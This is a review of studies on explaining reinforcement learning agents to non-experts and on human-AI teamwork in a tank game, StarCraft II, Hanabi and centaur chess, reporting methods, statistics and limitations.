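In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a much simpler game to test explanations of a real agent. A tank sits in the middle of a map divided into four quarters and must attack one quarter each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. Over 30,000 games, the agent learned to predict the future reward from each possible attack, and then chose the attack with the highest predicted reward.

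One kind of explanation splits that prediction by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, and each term on the right covers one type of reward, such as destroying enemy forts or damaging friendly ones. Suppose the agent expects +120 from destroying enemies and −30 from harming friends if it attacks a fort, and +70 and −5 if it attacks a tank. The totals are 90 and 65, so it attacks the fort. The separate numbers show that it accepts more harm to its friends for a larger gain, but they don't show which features of the map led to the prediction or whether the prediction is right.

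Another kind highlights the inputs that matter most. The researchers' software changed one property of an object, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the agent's predictions changed. It coloured the object more brightly if the change was large. A viewer can see that a tank's health matters, but not whether low health makes the tank a more attractive target. Highlighting can also suggest the wrong strategy, as it did with the Pong agent.

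A researcher can also show people example games, but what people learn depends heavily on which games are selected. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games, so a random sample of ten would include no defeats about 94% of the time. Showing only its defeats would reveal how opponents avoided large fights but make the agent look far weaker than it was. Examples show what an agent does in similar situations, but viewers have to guess why, and examples can't cover situations nobody has thought to try. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans from examples faced a similar problem.

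### What 124 people learned

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. One group saw no explanation of the agent's choices, one saw highlighted inputs, one saw predicted rewards, and one saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quarter of the map the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored mainly on four basic facts about the agent.

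People who saw both predicted rewards and highlighting wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Predicted rewards seemed to help more than highlighting. The groups that saw the rewards, with or without highlighting, did better than the groups that didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for highlighting was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. For four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people given no explanation predicted correctly. For several others, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In one of these, 77% of participants were wrong, usually because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or threatened an ally. In another, everyone who saw only the predicted rewards was wrong. No group showed signs of improving over the session.

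On three decisions, people given both explanations did worst and those given none did best. Some people with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while people with none could use a simple rule, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The two measures probably give conflicting results because much of a good description is too general to predict a particular move. Participants earned credit for writing that the agent tried to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote this had seen the predicted rewards. But that is true of nearly every reinforcement learning agent. To predict which quarter this one would attack, a person needed to know how much weight it gave to a fort, a damaged tank and its own health.

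Predicted rewards did help some people find a fault. The agent avoided attacking its friends whenever it could, but it predicted large penalties for attacking them even when it was about to attack an enemy. This came from its training, when it took some random actions to explore. At the end of training, 10% of its actions were still random, so if one of the four quarters held a friend, it would attack that friend by accident about once in 40 turns. Its predictions included the penalties for these accidents, and they stayed the same after training, when the random actions stopped.

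Only eight people pointed out this fault, and all of them had seen the predicted rewards. Only about half the participants had seen them, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But most people who saw the predicted rewards did not mention the fault, and someone could predict the agent's attacks fairly well without knowing about it.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) included an easier test, in which participants watched a clip of an agent playing Pac-Man and judged whether a set of highlighted images belonged to that clip. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, which suggests that people can learn to read such images, at least a little. Participants could match images to a clip they had just watched without knowing what the agent would do next, so the researchers tested prediction separately.

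### Reviewing decisions one at a time

The Oregon State group suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the tank agent because the agent had no model of how its game worked. So the group built a new game inside StarCraft II, along with an agent that searches ahead, much as AlphaZero does. Two players buy troops, which march along two lanes towards the enemy's bases. The explanation shows part of the agent's search: several possible purchases, the opponent's likely reply to each, the resulting position, and the estimated chance of winning.

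In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a comparison with 22 people. Eleven saw the search, and the other 11 saw explanations of an agent that didn't look ahead. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the second made 20. Talkative participants could inflate these counts, but ten people in the first group made at least one such statement, compared with five in the second. A predicted position is definite enough for people to check against the rules or what happens next.

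Participants still had to invent their own way of using the explanations. In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) gave them a procedure adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s and uses to assess training exercises. A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision, the participant considers what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what to learn from it. After the last decision, the participant draws lessons from all the decisions together. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues report that people in the early studies said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. These reports don't show whether it helped people find faults, which the group still had to test.

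Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. Everyone saw the same explanations of two of the agent's decisions, which contained ten known faults in its forecasts. In one fault, the agent expected two soldiers of a certain type on the next turn, although it had predicted only one building that could produce them and each building makes one per turn. In another, it gave itself a 0.1% chance of winning after one purchase and over 99% after a very similar one.

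Both groups predicted the agent's action and described what it had done. The review group also explained why they thought it had acted that way and what they would change. They then had to finish checking one line of the agent's search before starting another, and could label each problem they found. The averages per person were:

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
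| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified one of these faults | 18% | 12% |

The review helped people find more faults. A larger share of their reports were also correct, so the increase did not come just from careless reporting. Participants who used the review found about three times the share of faults that others found. Khanna and colleagues say they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an average odds ratio.

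The review group took significantly more time, which may explain some of the improvement. The study also can't separate the effect of the extra questions from those of the labels and the fixed order of checking. A useful follow-up would give the other group the same amount of time and tell them to check the lines one by one, without asking them for reasons or changes.

Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. The task was also easier than finding faults in an agent outside the laboratory. The researchers had chosen decisions that contained faults, exaggerated some faults that people found too hard to see, and told participants that the agent would lose. Participants did not have to predict which future games it would fail in, or decide when to overrule it. In Go and Dota 2, programs and people found serious weaknesses by trying to beat an agent, without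 any explanation of its choices.

### Explanations in the terms of the game

People with no training in AI could see the faults in that study because the explanations showed troops, bases and chances of winning. Andrulis and colleagues argue in *Domain-Level Explainability* that trust in a superhuman strategy requires explanations of this kind. They reason that people can't test a business strategy or military plan thousands of times to see how often it works, so they have to judge it partly by understanding it.

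Andrulis and colleagues then argue that existing methods don't provide this understanding. Highlighting inputs works well for pictures, which people take in at a glance, but less well for long plans with many variables. A simpler model that replaces the network is easier to read, but it probably won't preserve what made the strategy superhuman. Many researchers also judge an explanation by whether it lets people predict the agent's behaviour. Andrulis and colleagues object that this test assumes an expert can already recognise the right action. An explanation that made AlphaGo's move 37 predictable would have had to teach professionals something new about Go.

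According to the paper, explanations should cover what the agent expects to happen, what would change in hypothetical situations, how risky the plan is, and whether the agent's predictions are likely to hold in the current situation. An expert could discuss all of these without knowing how a neural network works. The paper lists these as requirements but gives no method for meeting them and reports no experiment.

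The main difficulty is that forecasts expressed in the terms of the game can be as wrong as the network that produces them. KataGo already gives players a win rate and a line of likely moves, but its win rate was badly wrong in the ring games. A person can reject a forecast that breaks the rules, such as two soldiers from one building, but an error is harder to spot when the forecast is legal and plausible. The requirement to say when predictions are unreliable would solve this problem if anyone could meet it, but the agent would have to recognise that a ring was unlike the positions in its training.

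A more direct approach is to write the strategy itself in a form that people can read. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, do this for chess with logical rules. One of their examples is the fork, a move that attacks two enemy pieces at once:

- move a piece to a new square
- from there, it attacks an enemy piece on one square
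- it also attacks an enemy piece on a different square

The conditions come from ordinary chess knowledge, so a player can criticise the rule before using it. For example, a player who followed a rule with only these conditions would fork even if the opponent could capture the forking piece. Finding the same flaw in a neural network might take thousands of games.

Their program learned new rules by looking for combinations of conditions that fitted moves beginners had played and excluded moves they had not. It learned from 1,297 positions with the beginners' moves, and the researchers tested the rules on 100 more. By Stockfish's evaluation, the rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did. Random play is a low standard, and the rules describe how beginners play, so they don't explain why a superhuman program chooses a move.

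Krishnan and colleagues also trained a network to write short programs for a simulated robot that moves around a grid, avoids walls, and picks up or puts down markers. The programs use instructions such as "while the path ahead is clear, move". On five of six tasks, the best programs scored at least as well as those from an earlier method. Their method tried at most 63 programs per task, while the earlier one tried between 295 and about 30,000. A readable program can still perform badly. On a scale up to 1.1, the best programs scored 1.1 at climbing stairs but only 0.23 at cleaning a house.

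When the readable program itself controls the robot, the explanation can't differ from the behaviour. That advantage disappears if the program only approximates a neural network, because the two may disagree in the unusual situations where a user needs help. Andrulis and colleagues also point out that readable rules soon become incomprehensible when there are many of them. Krishnan and colleagues did not test whether people understood their rules or played better after reading them, and they leave both questions to future work.

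### Blaming the wrong decision

Players who take advice from an agent also have to work out which advice was bad, which is hard when they learn the result only at the end of a game. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game. The player divides five aircraft between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one agent recommends how many aircraft should defend and another recommends how many should attack. Both are reinforcement learning agents, and neither gives the best advice at every level of difficulty.

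The defence agent tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived. Players scored better when they waited and sent defenders gradually, probably because each aircraft could stay active for only two minutes. The timing of attacks mattered less, so a player who kept losing would usually have gained most by changing the defence.

Parakh and Feigh analysed six games by each of 26 people. After a bad result, players who kept the same defence often switched from attacking early to attacking late, while after a good result they mostly kept their timing (p = 0.002 for the difference). The researchers interpret this as players blaming the wrong decision. Some players changed their defence after losing, but tended to stay with moderate strategies instead of moving to the one that worked best. After heavy losses, they became more defensive.

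The evidence that people blamed the wrong adviser is indirect. The researchers asked players what they thought of each agent's advice but haven't yet analysed the answers, so they inferred blame from what players did next. Both tasks used the same five aircraft, so a player who delayed an attack may have wanted to keep some in reserve for defence. The researchers also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, without proving that it was best. Players had little information to learn from. They could follow the damage during play, but the message at the end of each game showed every negative score as zero, so a narrow defeat looked the same as a heavy one.

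Learning agents face the same problem when their only feedback on a game is its result, but they can average over millions of games, while these players had six. Parakh and Feigh suggest showing how much each decision contributed to the result. In this game, a replay from the same position with only the defence changed would show a player whether the defence was at fault. The replay would have to keep the enemy actions and chance events the same, or a lucky second attempt could make the wrong decision look responsible.

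## Hanabi and team chess: relying on a learned partner

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can see everybody's cards except their own, so they have to rely on their partners, unlike players of the naval game, who were free to ignore their two advisers.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and together score a point for each card they place, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The players may not communicate about the cards in any other way. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the players regain a token by discarding a card or completing a pile. The game ends if they misplace a third card.

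### Private conventions

Hints taken literally often leave a player unsure whether a card is safe to play. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives the example of a card that hints have narrowed to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. Eight unseen cards match the hints and three of them can be played, so playing the card would fail with probability 5/8. But if both players understand that the latest hint meant "play this card now", the card is safe to play. A shared rule of this kind is called a convention.

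In public Hanabi games between people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. The cards people chose failed 5.3% of the time, while the card that looked safest on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time. In simulated games between rule-based programs, plays failed 0.6 points more often than predicted. The people played on a website whose community publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players probably depend on conventions less.

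Agents that learn by self-play also develop conventions, but nothing makes these match anyone else's. Suppose a red hint could mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint "discard your oldest", or the other way round. Both versions work equally well if the partners agree. In self-play they always agree, because they are copies of the same network, and training reinforces whichever version appeared first. Two separate training runs would agree only half the time, and a real game has far more than two possible conventions. A good Hanabi strategy can therefore be useless with the wrong partner, whereas an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker is safe against any opponent. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that when agents from separate runs were paired, the teams scored only slightly above zero.

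A training method called Other-Play removes some of these arbitrary choices. The five colours are interchangeable under the rules, so the method trains agents to play in ways that would still work if their partner's colours had different names. Other-Play agents averaged 24.1 points with copies of themselves and 22.5 with separately trained versions, but only 15.8 with people in a small test. Some of these agents still use any colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. This convention works whatever the colours are called, but a person would have to watch many games to figure it out.

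### The MIT study

In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared Other-Play with SmartBot, then the strongest program with hand-written rules (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). They expected people to score better with Other-Play and to prefer it. After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with each partner without knowing which was which.

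The team scores with the two partners did not differ reliably (p = 0.709), but scores varied so much that a study of 29 people could easily miss a moderate difference. One person's three-game totals with the two partners differed by 57 points out of a possible 75.

Participants' preference for SmartBot was much clearer. At the end, they compared the partners directly on eight questions, including which one they preferred, trusted more and understood better, and favoured SmartBot on all but mental workload, where opinions were split. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

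The 19 participants who described themselves as highly experienced rated the learned agent, Other-Play, worse than the ten others did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* says that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent, which overstates the result, since novices rated the two partners similarly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts depend on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner disrupts. Experts probably also expected their partner to interpret hints as a person would. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

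This study measured performance by the team's score, and liking and trust by questionnaire. The two trust questions gave different results. Participants said they trusted SmartBot more when they compared the partners directly, but their agreement with "I do not trust the agent" after each game did not differ reliably between the partners.

None of these answers shows whether people relied on their partner at the right moments. Fukushima and colleagues have better evidence on this, from records of 228 people who played with three other programs. Two of the programs chose hints by reasoning about intent, and the third, called Outer, did not. Based on literal information alone, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three programs (38–41%). But only 14.4% of plays actually failed with one of the intent-reasoning programs, compared with 34.4% with Outer. People seem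 to have read meaning into Outer's hints that was mostly not there, although the records can't show what they were thinking.

### Learned partners since 2021

People don't dislike every learned partner. Off-Belief Learning trains agents in levels. First-level agents interpret hints as though their partner had chosen them at random, so they use only the hints' literal content. Second-level agents assume their partner plays like a first-level agent, and so on. This ties the agents' conventions to what the hints literally say.

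Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight programs. Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, a combined measure covering trust, predictability and understanding. SmartBot and Other-Play were rated about equally this time, possibly because fewer of the participants were experts. When a program that moved at random was excluded, the team's score correlated at only 0.20 with the teamwork rating, accounting for about 4% of its variation.

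Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. When people flagged a card their partner had played as questionable, 43% of the time the partner already had enough information to tell that the card would fail. Siu and colleagues also estimate that if a program discarded cards known to be playable one percentage point more often, the rating would fall by nine points out of about 35. This estimate is shaky because it rests on seven programs that all made this mistake at most 0.5% of the time.

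Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer simulated human players as standard test partners in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained these players on more than 147,000 human games and refined them through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human style. In two-player games with these partners, Off-Belief Learning averaged 21.0 points and ordinary self-play averaged 10.2. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, scored 5.4, or 9.9 when given a description of the players' conventions. In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score of the entrants, 14.6, but that test did not include Off-Belief Learning.

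The imitations choose the same move as a person about 63% of the time in two-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the imitations still need testing with people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) provides some evidence from live games, in which two agents built with human data outscored human experts when both played with a varied group of strangers. The experts did better than the agents when their partners were other experts, though each group played few games.

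Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, give the agent the conventions in advance. A language model reads a written guide to them and writes a program that plays Hanabi. In a hybrid version, a neural network then learns by self-play with an extra penalty for departing from that program's moves. The table gives average scores with different partners:

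| Agent | Copy of itself | Imitations of people | Bot that follows taught conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, without the guide | 20.6 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, with the guide | 21.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

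The hybrid's advantage with the imitations is modest, especially since Off-Belief Learning scored 21.0 in the original challenge. The improvement with the convention-following bot is much larger. Chirra and colleagues warn that these results are not evidence of effective coordination with real people.

Off-Belief agents also lack the human technique of using a hint about one card to say something about another. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, found that when people played a card straight after a colour hint that pointed to a different card, they failed 61 percentage points less often than expected from literal information alone. For the highest level of Off-Belief Learning, the difference was 14 percentage points. Such plays are rare, and this agent still averaged a score of 24.2 with copies of itself, compared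 with 18.5 in the human games.

### Choosing between two chess players

Partners in Hanabi have different information, whereas partners in chess see the same position but can suggest different moves, and somebody has to decide which to play. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments let people team up with chess programs. These teams consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any person. The players said it helped to know where they were better than their program and where they were worse.

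Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated a team of this kind without any human participants. Maia, a network that learned to imitate human games at the level of a strong amateur, took the person's place. Its partner was a Leela Chess Zero network of similar strength, which had learned by self-play. Neither used search. When they agreed on a move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a manager chose between the two suggestions. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw:

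| Player or manager | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Manager trained by reinforcement learning | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |

The expert was also an engine, a newer version of Stockfish. With deep search, it would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but as manager it never got the team above 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is probably because of the "curse of knowledge". The expert rates a suggested move by how well the expert itself could play from there, but Maia and Leela play the later moves. For example, one move might win 90% of the time with expert play but 40% with this team, while another wins 70% and 60%. The expert would pick the first, although the team would win more often with the second.

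The trained manager saw only the position, not the suggested moves, and chose whose move to play. During training, the researchers took positions where the players disagreed and played the game out after each suggestion, and the manager learned which player's moves led to better results. This gave it practice with these two players against this opponent, which the expert lacked. The result shows that knowing the partners can matter more than knowing chess better, but an expert with the same practice might outperform the manager.

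A person whose engine recommends an unexpected move faces the same problem as the manager. To judge how much to trust the engine, the person needs to know where both they and the engine tend to go wrong, and being good at chess doesn't guarantee that. The trained manager didn't seem to follow any simple rule that a person could copy. The researchers compared the positions where it chose Maia with those where it chose Leela on 15 features, such as the material on the board and the number of legal moves, and no single feature separated the two groups well. A simpler manager that used a weighted sum of the features chose the same player every time.

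The trained manager's advantage disappeared when Leela was stronger than Maia. In the first of three unequal teams, both managers did better than Leela alone, but the expert helped more. In the other two, neither manager helped. The oracle still achieved large gains by simulating how the game would continue after each suggestion, which is impossible in a real game because it requires knowing exactly how the opponent will reply. The weaker player's useful contributions were also concentrated in a few important decisions, which makes them hard to learn.

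### Better than either alone

An engine can improve a person's results even when the engine would do better by itself. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate these cases by writing P for performance:

improvement = P(person and machine) − P(person)

synergy = P(person and machine) − the higher of P(person) and P(machine)

If a person scores 50 alone, a machine scores 80 alone and the pair scores 70, the improvement is 20 but the synergy is −10. The machine's help raises the person's score, but letting the machine decide everything would raise it further.

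In the evenly matched chess team, the trained manager achieved a synergy of 0.14 over Maia, the better player. The expert manager's team also scored higher than either of its players, but its synergy is strongly negative if the expert counts as a member, because the expert would have scored 0.94 alone. The MIT study of Hanabi measured neither quantity. Nobody can play Hanabi alone, so a test would need to compare mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of machines.

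Researchers seldom test for synergy. Of the 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026 that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven evaluated synergy or complementary strengths, and none of those involved language models. The true number may be lower, because their category doesn't separate synergy from simple improvement. They also cite a 2024 analysis of experiments in many fields, which found that, on average, machines improved people's performance but the pairs did no better than the stronger partner alone.

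As engines improve, a person has fewer chances to correct them but just as many chances to spoil a good move. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the person's useful contribution may then shift to choosing and configuring the engines. In tournaments that allow engines, ordinary chess strength predicts results less well. Shoresh and Loewenstein still doubt that someone who knew no chess could manage a team. Their trained manager learned to pay more attention to pieces under attack, even though nobody taught it how the pieces move.
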